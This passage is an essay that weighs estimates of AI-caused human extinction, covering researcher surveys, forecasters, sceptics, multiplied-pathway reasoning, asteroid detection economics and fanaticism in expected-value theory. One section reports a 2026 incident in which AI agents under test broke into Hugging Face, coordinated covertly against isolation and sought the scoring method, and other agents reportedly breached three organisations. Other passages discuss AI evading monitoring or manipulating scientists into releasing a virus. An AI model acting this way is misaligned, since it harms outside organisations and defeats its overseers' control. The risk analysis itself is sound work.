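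People could also use AI to cause a catastrophe deliberately, even if the system's goals didn't conflict with ours. A terrorist, for example, might use AI to help design a deadly virus. AI might also make wars more destructive or more likely to escalate. Extinction is harder to cause in these ways, because a virus would have to reach virtually everyone and can't seek out survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that Millett and Snyder-Beattie thought extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely, while Ord put the risk as high as 1 in 30 this century.

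### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues approach the problem from the other side and ask what would have to go right. They look a few thousand years ahead and count three outcomes as destruction: extinction, a population that stays drastically reduced for thousands of years, and a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. They describe four main ways in which humanity might escape:

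- Scientists might never manage to build AI that is powerful enough to threaten us. But progress has been fast, and the AI might not need to be superhuman. Millions of human-level systems running the economy and the armed forces could be dangerous enough.
- Governments might ban it. But each country and company gains by carrying on while the others stop, so they may not agree to a ban until there has been an alarming accident.
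- Powerful systems might have no goal that harming us would serve. They might care only about obscure mathematics, for instance. But companies would have little use for such systems and would go on to build others.
- People might reliably catch and disable dangerous systems. But this has to work for thousands of years against systems that keep improving. If it fails with a probability of only 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one failure in a thousand years is 63%.

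Any one of these safeguards is enough, so AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. The probability is

P = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄

where each f is the chance that a safeguard fails, given that the ones before it have failed. If each has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance of working, it is 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is 1 in 10,000.

Cappelen and colleagues think that 90% is too optimistic, given the difficulties with each safeguard, and that the risk is at least 5%. They point out that to reach a lower figure, someone who is 80% sure that scientific barriers or a ban will prevent powerful AI must also be more than 75% sure that one of the other two safeguards would work if powerful AI did arrive.

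The inputs are guesses, and the number of safeguards is partly a choice. If each has a 50% chance of failing, two safeguards would give a risk of 25% and six would give 1.6%, so 6.25% deserves little weight. The calculation is more useful for showing how hard it is to justify a very low total. Someone who is 99% sure that the optimist's 1 in 10,000 is right, and gives the pessimist's 66% a 1% chance of being right, should put the overall risk at about 0.7%, nearly all of it from the pessimist's figure.

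### What AI researchers think

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, the largest of its kind at the time. Some of them estimated the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority of researchers gave very high answers.

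AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, repeated it in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median estimate had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 researchers and used 1,580 of the 2,052 replies. About half of the people who answered some version of the question put the risk at 10% or more, and a quarter put it at 25% or more.

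The response rate was 10%, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. The 1,489 people who answered one of the three versions of the question gave an average estimate of 18.2%. Even if everyone else on the mailing list thought the risk was zero, the average for the whole list would still be about 1.4%. The leading AI companies publish less than they used to, so their staff are probably underrepresented, which may bias the average in the other direction.

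The wording of the question is a bigger problem. In the same survey, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same odds for 2098. Since such similar questions produced answers 56 years apart, the answers about extinction could be just as sensitive to wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also warns of framing effects, and of samples that overrepresent people who are optimistic about what AI can do.

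Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of an earlier round of the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it randomly assigned people to three versions of the question, one of which asked only about the next hundred years, and that every version had a median answer of 5% or 10% in 2023. This is good evidence that small changes in wording don't matter much. But all three versions mentioned extinction, so comparing them can't show how much mentioning it affects the answers. In a separate study of over 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. These findings are compatible because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something else.

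The estimates also depend heavily on who answers. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate before the discussion was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how language models answered the exact question from the 2023 survey. The models learned from human writing, which probably includes these surveys, so their agreement with the results adds little evidence.

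### Forecasters and AI developers

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in late 2022 in which AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records of predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade each other, but hardly anyone changed their mind. Both groups estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction, not counting disempowerment, by 2100. The experts' median was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less.

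The superforecasters' track record is a reason to take them seriously, but they earned it on questions whose answers were known within a few years. They also made these forecasts before most of the recent progress in AI.

More recent expert panels have mostly considered smaller disasters. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. They thought that if nothing changes, 18 of these risks each have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people, so we can learn very little about its likelihood from these figures.

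Some people who build AI give much higher estimates than the forecasters did. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with everyone's lives. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on aligning AI with human values, agreed that the danger was real and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% didn't seem unreasonable. He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

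*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Others give no number, such as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

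At the other extreme, Vasco Grilo guesses that humanity has a one-in-a-million chance of going extinct from any cause in the next ten years, so his figure for AI can't be higher than that. He compares the one-in-a-million figure with his own chance of being killed by lightning over the same period.

| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None stated | 5% (median) |
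| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None stated | 10% (median) |
| AI experts, tournament of 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters, tournament of 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction | 10 years | Over 10% |
| Grilo | Extinction from any cause | 10 years | 0.0001% |

Hubinger and Grilo are discussing the same outcome over a similar period, and their estimates differ by a factor of at least 100,000.

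### Are these probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think we should expect this disagreement when people make up numbers. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, none of which works for existential risk from AI.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents. Forecasters have compared AI with the industrial revolution and with the extinction of animal species, but neither comparison helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another way is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and understand how the frequency of impacts falls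 as their size increases. Nobody has such a theory for technological progress or for how governments will respond to it.

That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good record can't show whether a forecaster is good at estimating very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts except that she never goes below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, it takes about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better one will score higher under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

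They also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to something that happens, so unsure forecasters have a reason to give higher estimates.

The argument about track records is weaker than it looks. The enormous numbers arise because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which questions each one gets hides the difference between them. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under either rule. Simply counting how many of the predicted events happen would take even fewer questions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost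 certainly none of them will happen, but if 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that. So we can detect people who exaggerate small risks if we ask them about enough small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor could still reply that doing well on those questions doesn't show that someone understands AI.

They are right that nobody should treat 10% as a measurement. Governments owe people a better explanation than a forecaster's hunch when they impose restrictive rules, such as a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download. But uncertainty about a probability isn't a reason to think it is low. If there are no similar past events and no reliable theory, sceptics can't justify an estimate of one in a billion any more than Hubinger can justify 10%. A government that ignores the risk because the estimates are unreliable is also judging how large the risk is.

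The estimates would also have to be extraordinarily biased for the corrected figure to be near 10^-18. If the superforecasters exaggerated the risk a thousandfold, the corrected median would still be about 1 in 260,000, or four trillion times 10^-18.

### Could AI survive without people?

Other critics base their argument on the physical world. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that someone might build a superintelligent system, but they think it would be very unlikely to wipe us out. They wrote soon after many leading researchers signed a statement that compared the danger of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

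They say that one species drives another extinct by competing with it for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment. AI doesn't compete with us for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and data centres. A system that killed everyone would soon stop working, so an intelligent one should want to keep us alive. It would stop needing us only if machines could run everything from the mines to the chip factories, and robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. AI also can't hunt us unless somebody gives it control of weapons. People could therefore notice the danger and stop at each step towards a fully automated economy or an automated arsenal.

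Richards and colleagues compare the argument for prioritizing AI risk to Pascal's wager. They also doubt that AI researchers really believe in the danger, because researchers who did would be calling for an end to AI research or for attacks on data centres.

This is a strong argument against a sudden takeover by anything like today's systems. It is much weaker over the centuries or millennia that Cappelen and colleagues consider, because a system that depends on people has a reason to wait until it no longer needs them. The checkpoints work only if somebody stops at them, and every step towards automation is profitable for whoever takes it first. The argument also assumes that the AI plans carefully for its own survival, but a terrorist who uses AI to make a virus may not care whether the data centres keep running.

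The point about what researchers believe is also weak. Someone can think that a technology has a 10% chance of killing everyone and still oppose bombing data centres because that might start a war. People may also keep working on something they fear because they expect their rivals to build it anyway. The argument for taking AI risk seriously also doesn't need infinite stakes, as Pascal's does. A 1% chance of everyone dying would be alarming on any ordinary view. Richards and colleagues call extinction extremely unlikely but "not an impossibility", and they give no number of their own.

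A system might also get people to act for it. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project points out that scientists already ask AI which experiments to run, so a much cleverer system might trick one of them into making and releasing a deadly virus. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, suggests that it could use an automated laboratory instead. Eric Xing, a computer scientist who also has a doctorate in microbiology, replies that making a virus takes more than a design, because every step has to happen in the right order and under the right conditions, and one mistake ruins the process. He says that if it were easy, designing drugs would be easy too.

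If Xing is right, any single attempt would probably fail. That doesn't establish how likely a system is to fail if it can try many times and learn from each attempt, though each attempt also gives people another chance to notice. In the same report, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute complains that nobody can disprove the predictions of doom. That is true of extinction itself, since no one would be left to check, but researchers can test some of the steps that lead there, such as whether AI systems evade human monitoring and whether they can do laboratory work without help.

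### What happened in 2026

Some of these steps have now happened outside the laboratory. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The OpenAI researchers running the test didn't know about the break-in, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

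OpenAI later reported it had traced the attack to its own agents on July 20, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. Other AI companies soon disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic, for example, said its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

These incidents are evidence about particular steps in the pathway. They show that AI systems can coordinate an attack on a real company, that they will use forbidden methods to pursue an ordinary goal, and that the people in charge can fail to notice while it is happening. But the agents weren't trying to harm anyone, and they did nothing in the physical world that would help to kill people. They also didn't have to keep running against determined opposition, and OpenAI was able to contain them once it realised what had happened.

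We can't infer the probability of extinction from the incidents, because we don't know how much more likely they are in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. If they are twice as likely, someone who initially put the probability at 5% should raise it to about 9.5%. If they are almost equally likely in both, the estimate should hardly change.

The break-ins may even have made people safer by frightening them. Cappelen and colleagues think that an accident is most likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if no simple fix would have prevented it. AI clearly caused the Hugging Face attack, but the damage was small and poor test procedures are easy to blame. Since then, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has told staff that he is open to slowing down, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly called for slower development, though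 neither statement amounts to a ban.

### What would justify 10^-18?

In the model with four safeguards, the risk is 10^-18 if each safeguard fails only once in about 32,000 cases. The last safeguard would have to be that reliable even in a world where powerful AI exists, no ban has held, and the AI's goals conflict with ours, and nobody has evidence of reliability close to that.

The alternative is to show that one safeguard is almost perfect. Suppose someone is convinced that dangerously powerful AI is impossible, but allows a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. The other three safeguards must still all fail together in less than one in a trillion cases. Physicists who defended particle colliders could point to vast numbers of natural collisions that had done no harm. AI has no comparable record, and Alexander argued that people's forecasts about technology aren't nearly accurate enough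 to make up for the lack of one.

A few prominent sceptics have nevertheless given figures this low, if taken literally. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has put the chance of doom at 0%. In 2023, the software engineer Grady Booch compared it to the chance that all the oxygen in his room spontaneously moves to one corner. An ordinary room contains over 10^26 oxygen molecules, so the chance that they all gather in one eighth of it is about 1 divided by a number with 10^26 digits, which is far smaller than 10^-18. Physicists can justify such a number because they know how gas molecules move and roughly how many there are. Nobody knows anything comparable about AI, and Booch probably meant only that he wasn't worried.

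Other well-known sceptics have not claimed that the risk is anywhere near this low. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2024 that it was below 0.01% and that an asteroid was more likely to wipe us out, but his figure is only an upper limit. Grilo gives a specific estimate of one in a million, which is a trillion times larger than 10^-18.

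## What is a rational response to a risk whose pathway is known?

Knowing how a catastrophe could happen doesn't make it likely. Astronomers understand how an asteroid could devastate the Earth, and they put the chance that one at least 10 kilometres wide will hit us in the next century at about 1 in 150 million. Knowing the pathway is still useful because it lets people estimate the risk step by step, interrupt the pathway, and watch for signs that the estimate was wrong.

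### Multiplying the steps

A pathway leads to catastrophe only if every step happens, so its probability is a product:

P = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

Suppose a catastrophe requires six independent steps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance. The chance that all six happen is (10^-3)^6 = 10^-18. Ten heads in a row also has a chance of about 1 in 1,000, so this is about the chance of 60 heads in a row. Someone can arrive at 10^-18 without claiming extraordinary confidence about any single step.

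The calculation depends on the steps being independent, and one event often makes several of them likelier at once. A world war, for example, could weaken hospitals, trade and governments together. Suppose there is a 1% chance that some common cause of this kind raises every step to 1 in 10. Then

P = 0.99 × (10^-3)^6 + 0.01 × (10^-1)^6 ≈ 10^-8

which is ten billion times larger. Checking the steps one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem. The overall chance of each step only rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 500, and six steps at 1 in 500 multiply to about 6 × 10^-17. An analyst could get every step right and still underestimate the total by a factor of more than 100 million.

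A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight. If failures were independent, both engines on a twin-engine airliner would fail in the same hour about once in 160 billion hours. But a single cause can disable both, as a flock of geese did to an airliner over New York in 2009.

Later steps can also be likely once the earlier ones have happened. Kent lists five conditions for a collider to destroy the Earth with a strangelet. Stable strange matter must exist, some lumps of it must have a negative charge, the collider must be able to make one, the lump must survive as it slows down, and it must then start a runaway reaction. Physicists have convincing arguments against the first three, but Kent notes that if those three conditions held, the last two would be plausible. Giving each condition a 1 in 1,000 chance produces a probability of 10^-15. If the last two are even bets instead,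 the probability is 2.5 × 10^-10, which is 250,000 times higher. Neither figure includes the chance, stressed by Ord and colleagues, that the whole argument is flawed.

### Why detailed stories mislead

People also make the opposite mistake and find a catastrophe more believable when somebody describes it in detail. "A nuclear war starts this century" must be at least as likely as "a nuclear war starts this century after hackers make a satellite report a false attack". The longer version feels more convincing because it explains how the war begins, but each detail is another thing that has to be true. Psychologists call judging the longer version more likely the conjunction fallacy. A story with ten steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, has only a 35% chance of coming true.

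Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that this distorts research on existential risk. They think speculative dangers such as AI get priority over climate change because people can tell "a seemingly more complete story" about them, while data limit what anyone can claim about the climate. This is a good reason to distrust a persuasive scenario, but not to conclude that the danger is small, since a scenario covers only one way a catastrophe could happen.

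### Blocking and watching the steps

If every step is necessary, halving the chance of any one of them halves the risk, so it makes sense to work on whichever step is easiest to change, even if it isn't the most frightening. Removing a cause that the steps share may reduce the risk more. In the six-step example, halving the chance of one step lowers the risk from 10^-8 to 5 × 10^-9, while removing the common cause lowers it to 10^-18.

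Watching for the early steps is an inexpensive way to test the estimate. If the first step happens, the chance that the common cause is present rises from 1% to about 50%. If the second step happens too, it rises to 99%, and the chance that the remaining four steps follow is about 1 in 10,000, compared with one in a trillion if we still assumed the steps were independent. People can therefore agree in advance that a particular early step will trigger more spending or a halt to whatever is causing the danger. This works only if the steps are visible and far enough apart to leave time to act.

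### What is it worth to find out?

Economists measure the *value of information* by how much better a decision is likely to turn out if people learn something before they make it. Suppose a town's dam has a 1% chance of a hidden crack that will make it burst and do $100 million of damage. Reinforcing the dam costs $2 million. The expected loss from doing nothing is $1 million, so the town shouldn't pay for reinforcement.

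Now suppose an inspection would find any crack. The town would then spend $2 million only if there was one, so its expected cost would fall from $1 million to $20,000. The inspection would be worth up to $980,000, even though it would probably find nothing. The inspection would be worthless if the town couldn't do anything about a crack.

The six-step risk has the same structure. If the common cause is present, the risk is 10^-6, and removing it would save an expected 8,200 of the people alive today, worth $82 billion at $10 million a life. Suppose removing the risk costs $10 billion. At the current estimate of 10^-8, the benefit is only $820 million, so removing it isn't worth the cost. But a study that could settle whether the common cause exists has a 1% chance of finding that it does, in which case removing the risk would have a net benefit of $72 billion. The study is therefore worth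 up to $720 million.

If everybody were certain that the risk was 10^-18, the same study would be worth less than 8 cents, so its value comes entirely from doubt about the estimate. Even if the study found the common cause, the $10 billion might do more good elsewhere, since bed nets could save 8,200 people for about $33 million.

### Looking for asteroids

Asteroid detection is the clearest real case of paying for information about an existential risk. In 1996, NASA began the Spaceguard Survey to find large asteroids that might hit the Earth. According to Greaves and MacAskill, by 2012 it had cost $71 million and tracked over 90% of nearby asteroids at least 1 kilometre wide, including all of those at least 10 kilometres wide across more than 99% of the sky.

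Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, compares the odds of an asteroid impact before and after searches for near-Earth objects. Based on past impacts, the estimated chance of an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres wide hitting the Earth in a century was 1 in 5,000, and the chance for a larger one was 1 in 1.5 million. The searches lowered these estimates to 1 in 120,000 and 1 in 150 million.

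Astronomers didn't move a single asteroid to achieve this. They learned that the ones they had found weren't on course to hit us. The searches could have saved lives only if they had found one that was. MacAskill points out in an extract on Big Think that governments could then have spent enormous sums on deflecting it and on stockpiling food in case that failed. Newberry therefore asks how much people should have been willing to pay to learn the result, and calculates the cost per life saved as

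cost ÷ (P × D × A)

where P is the chance of an impact, D is the expected number of deaths if it happens, and A is the chance that early detection prevents them.

Thorstad attributes to Greaves and MacAskill an estimate that the early searches cost just 14 cents per life saved. The version of their paper from June 2021 implies a slightly higher figure. They assume that a 10-kilometre asteroid would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that early warning would remove 5% of that risk. With 10^18 future lives at stake, the cost per life is

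$71 million ÷ (1/1,500,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 10^18) ≈ 21 cents

The same formula gives 14 cents if the chance of an impact is one in a million. Every 21 cents spent on the survey lowered the risk of extinction by about 10^-18, the test value.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Newberry thinks a fuller cost estimate that includes more recent spending is about $600 million. The table shows the formula's results for both costs. For asteroids under 10 kilometres wide, it uses his assumption that an impact would kill a quarter of 7.5 billion people.

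| Lives counted | Cost per life if the searches cost $71 million | If they cost $600 million |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from an asteroid 1 to 10 km wide | $3,700 | $31,600 |
| Extinction, people alive now | $26 million | $220 million |
| Extinction, 10^14 future lives | $2,100 | $18,000 |
| Extinction, 10^18 future lives | 21 cents | $1.80 |

The 5% chance of preventing the deaths is Newberry's cautious placeholder, which Greaves and MacAskill adopt. Newberry notes that nobody has ever averted an impact. If the true chance is 0.5%, every figure in the table is ten times higher. The estimate of 10^18 lives assumes that humanity survives its other dangers. If humanity instead faces Thorstad's constant risk of one in six per century, there are only about 60 billion future lives to save, and even the cheaper version of the searches cost $3.6 million per expected life saved.

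The searches were still a good investment. Even at the higher cost, preventing deaths from the smaller asteroids cost $31,600 per life saved, far below the roughly $10 million US agencies are willing to pay. This part of the case doesn't depend on counting future generations or on tiny probabilities of extinction.

The success of earlier asteroid searches has made further searching less valuable. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that finding the remaining 10-kilometre asteroids would cost at most another $1.2 billion. Each $100 spent would lower the risk of extinction by about 3 × 10^-19. If 10^18 lives are at stake, that saves an expected 0.3 lives, at about $330 a life. If only 10^14 are at stake, the cost is over $3 million a life, and bed nets are much more cost-effective. In a 2013 review, Open Philanthropy cited an estimate that the remaining risk from all asteroids was equivalent to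 fewer than 100 deaths a year.

Newer telescopes mainly look for smaller asteroids that could destroy a city. The Darden School of Business reports that Asa Palley, a decision scientist there, and his colleagues compared telescope options using a decision tree with more than 200 branches. They found that asteroids up to 140 metres wide pose a greater total danger than those over 500 metres, because about 150,000 of the small ones are nearby and astronomers have located hardly any. The $700 million Vera Rubin telescope in Chile is worth its cost if a life is valued at more than $1.18 million. Adding an $800 million space telescope is worthwhile if a life is valued at more than $3 million. The US road safety agency values a life at $14.2 million, well above both thresholds.

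### What risks do people already guard against?

People routinely take precautions against risks of around one in a million. Pilots rehearse engine failures, although engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. In an election with 10 million voters, one vote has at best about a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result, but many people still think voting is worthwhile for the sake of everyone the result affects. We can't dismiss a risk of this size merely because the number is small, though it may not deserve more money.

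These examples don't justify acting on a risk of 10^-18, which is a trillion times smaller. Precautions in aviation are worthwhile because there are so many flights. With 100 million flights a year, an accident with a 10^-18 chance of happening on each flight would happen about once in ten billion years. Crossing a road without looking both ways carries perhaps an 8-in-a-million chance of injury. Someone who did this every day for 80 years would have about a one-in-five chance of being hurt, whereas a daily 10^-18 risk would add up to only 3 × 10^-14 over the same period.

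But a tiny reduction in risk can be a sound reason to act if it is one person's share of what a larger effort achieves. A $100 contribution to the early asteroid searches lowered the risk of extinction by only about 5 × 10^-16. That figure is based on the programme's average effect per dollar, so the contribution was a good use of money if the whole programme was.

Official safety limits become much stricter when applied to a risk that threatens everyone. Kent's limit of 10^-15 per year comes from scaling up the British rules on nuclear waste. A one-in-a-million chance of eight deaths equals 0.000008 expected deaths. For a risk that could kill all 8.2 billion people, the probability must be about 10^-15 to give the same number.

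Tonn (2009), in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, derives an even stricter limit from three duties: to treat future generations fairly, to let humanity finish what it has begun, and to keep its options open. He concludes that the risk of extinction is acceptable only if it is 10^-20 or less. The test value of 10^-18 is within Kent's limit for people alive today but is a hundred times Tonn's limit.

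A limit on acceptable risk makes most sense as a rule for people who want to create a new danger, such as physicists planning an experiment, because they can avoid the risk by not going ahead. It isn't a guide to what we should spend money on. Natural risks already exceed Tonn's limit. If the impact of a 10-kilometre asteroid has a 1% chance of ending humanity, the remaining risk is about 7 × 10^-11 this century, billions of times higher than he allows. Somebody could reasonably refuse to let a company impose a pointless 10^-18 risk on the world and also refuse to spend a dollar on removing an existing risk of the same size.

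### Unknown and interacting pathways

We can estimate a pathway's probability only if someone has thought of the pathway. Gideon Futerman, who studies proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, argues in the talk *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* that researchers rely too much on simple accounts of how a single hazard could kill everyone. A complex account also includes how vulnerable people are, how exposed they are to the hazard, and how they respond. For somebody with a peanut allergy, the peanut is the hazard, the allergy is the vulnerability, and being in the same room as the peanut is the exposure.

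Futerman imagines a pandemic that spreads through international trade. Governments restrict transport to stop it, and the restrictions combine with the effects of climate change to cause famines around the world. Civilisation collapses, although neither the restrictions nor the warming alone would have caused the collapse.

The six-step example supports Futerman's view, because a fragile food or trade system could make many of the steps more likely at once. Missing pathways may matter even more. Futerman notes that Ord gives unforeseen risks from human activity a 1 in 30 chance, more than 30 times the chance he gives climate change.

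In reply to the talk, Ord agreed that both approaches are useful, but said he prefers to start with a simple model and add complexity only to correct a glaring fault, because other people can check a simple argument. Halstead asked Futerman why he rejected Halstead's low estimate for climate change. One of Futerman's reasons was that ruling out a contribution to existential risk should take more evidence than calling one plausible. Halstead replied that economists who add up the damage from warming find that it falls far short of a collapse of civilisation.

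Futerman's standard of evidence is too loose for setting priorities, because almost anything could plausibly contribute. Interactions can also make a disaster milder. In Kemp's scenario, a nuclear war stops the spraying of sunlight-reflecting particles, and rapid warming follows. But Futerman's research suggests that losing the particles would probably make the effects of such a war slightly less severe, because smoke from the war would be cooling the Earth at the same time.

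The complex approach is more helpful when it identifies a fixable weakness. One respondent to the talk cited New Zealand, which produces plenty of food but depends on road transport to distribute it, and has closed its only oil refinery. Securing its fuel supply would help in a war, a pandemic or a disaster nobody has thought of. Although a 10^-18 risk couldn't justify the expense, the many more probable emergencies might.

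### The precautionary principle

Under the *precautionary principle*, people should guard against a serious possible harm even without proof that it will happen. In the strictest version, anyone who wants to do something that might cause a catastrophe must first show that it is safe. Futerman compares the idea to standing at the edge of a dark forest. The forest may be harmless, but if we are safe where we are, it is wiser to stay out.

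But we may already face a risk of catastrophe whatever we do. Spraying particles to cool the planet could provoke a war, and temperatures would rise quickly if the spraying suddenly stopped. Without spraying, the world might warm enough to push ice sheets or ocean currents past their tipping points. As Futerman says, every option fails the test. If the principle has no minimum probability, it also forbids most of everyday life, since even crossing a street might carry a 10^-18 risk of setting off a global catastrophe.

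Precautions can be dangerous too. Cremer and Kemp warn that governments use the fear of disaster to justify emergency powers, and cite a study that found that natural disasters killed more people where the executive used more of these powers, after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to assume that drastic measures are the safe choice.

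Under a weaker version, uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing. This is sensible, but people still have to compare the risks of acting with those of waiting. For asteroids, it supports searching the sky, which is cheap and does little harm if there is nothing to find. It is less clear whether anyone should build a powerful deflection system before astronomers find an asteroid on course to hit the Earth, because someone could use the same system to steer one towards us.

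## Must a rational person follow expected value at any probability, however small?

Expected value can favour spending billions of dollars to remove a 10^-18 risk if enough future lives are at stake. Many people take this as a sign that the rule is flawed. But philosophers looking for a better one have found that every alternative also has consequences that are hard to accept, and they disagree about which are worst.

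### What fanaticism means

Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, gives an exact definition of the view that critics find absurd. *Fanaticism* is the claim that for any probability ε above zero, and any finite value v, there is some finite value V large enough that

an ε chance of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain.

Suppose someone must choose between saving one life for certain and taking a 10^-18 chance of saving many. A fanatic believes that the gamble is better if the number of lives is large enough. Someone who maximizes expected value would take the gamble for any number over 10^18. But fanaticism is a weaker claim than expected value, because someone who dislikes risk could require 10^30 lives and still be a fanatic. To reject fanaticism, a person has to hold that at some probability no number of lives would be enough.

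Wilkinson's main example is a choice between two charities. A $2,000 donation to the first would pay for bed nets and certainly save one life. The same donation to the second would fund research into running computers on positronium, an exotic form of matter, in the far future. That research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives. Expected value favours the research even if the chance is 10^-100. Wilkinson admits that this conclusion goes against his own intuition, but he thinks we should accept it.

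There is also a negative version, which fits spending on existential risk better. For any loss and any probability, however small, some greater loss is so bad that it is better to suffer the smaller loss for certain than to face that probability of the greater one. People often reason this way when the probabilities are ordinary. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, imagines a woman with a slight cough who misses her mother's birthday party because she might give her grandfather Covid. She is probably disappointing her mother for nothing, but she may still be right to stay at home. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning stops applying when the probability is small enough.

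### A mugger who has read the research

*Pascal's mugger strikes again* (Dylan Balfour, 2021) describes a mugger who, unlike Bostrom's, doesn't claim magical powers. The mugger approaches a descendant of Pascal who also maximises expected value. Citing research on existential risk, he points out that humanity could have an enormous future and that even everyday actions have some minute chance of affecting whether that future happens. Both claims are plausible, so his argument is harder to dismiss than a story about magic.

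Suppose the victim's wallet contains $4,000, enough to save one life with bed nets, and that he accepts Bostrom's figures, which imply 10^50 future lives in expectation. Handing over the wallet is then better than buying nets if it raises humanity's chance of survival by more than 10^-50.

Keeping the wallet might also save humanity, but as with Yudkowsky's mugger, the chance of that would have to almost exactly equal the chance that handing it over would. A difference of 10^-50 is enough for the mugger's argument to work, and nobody can estimate probabilities to 50 decimal places.

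### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why it is so hard to avoid fanaticism. In their example, you are about to die, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. You accept. He then keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999.

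| Trades accepted | Years of life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 41,400 | 10^41,400 | About 10^-18 |

Each trade looks excellent because it multiplies your expected years of life by almost ten. But after 41,400 trades, you have given up a guaranteed year of life for a ticket that almost certainly won't work.

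Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- *Recklessness* is nearly the same as fanaticism. For any sure prize and any probability above zero, some larger prize at that probability is better.
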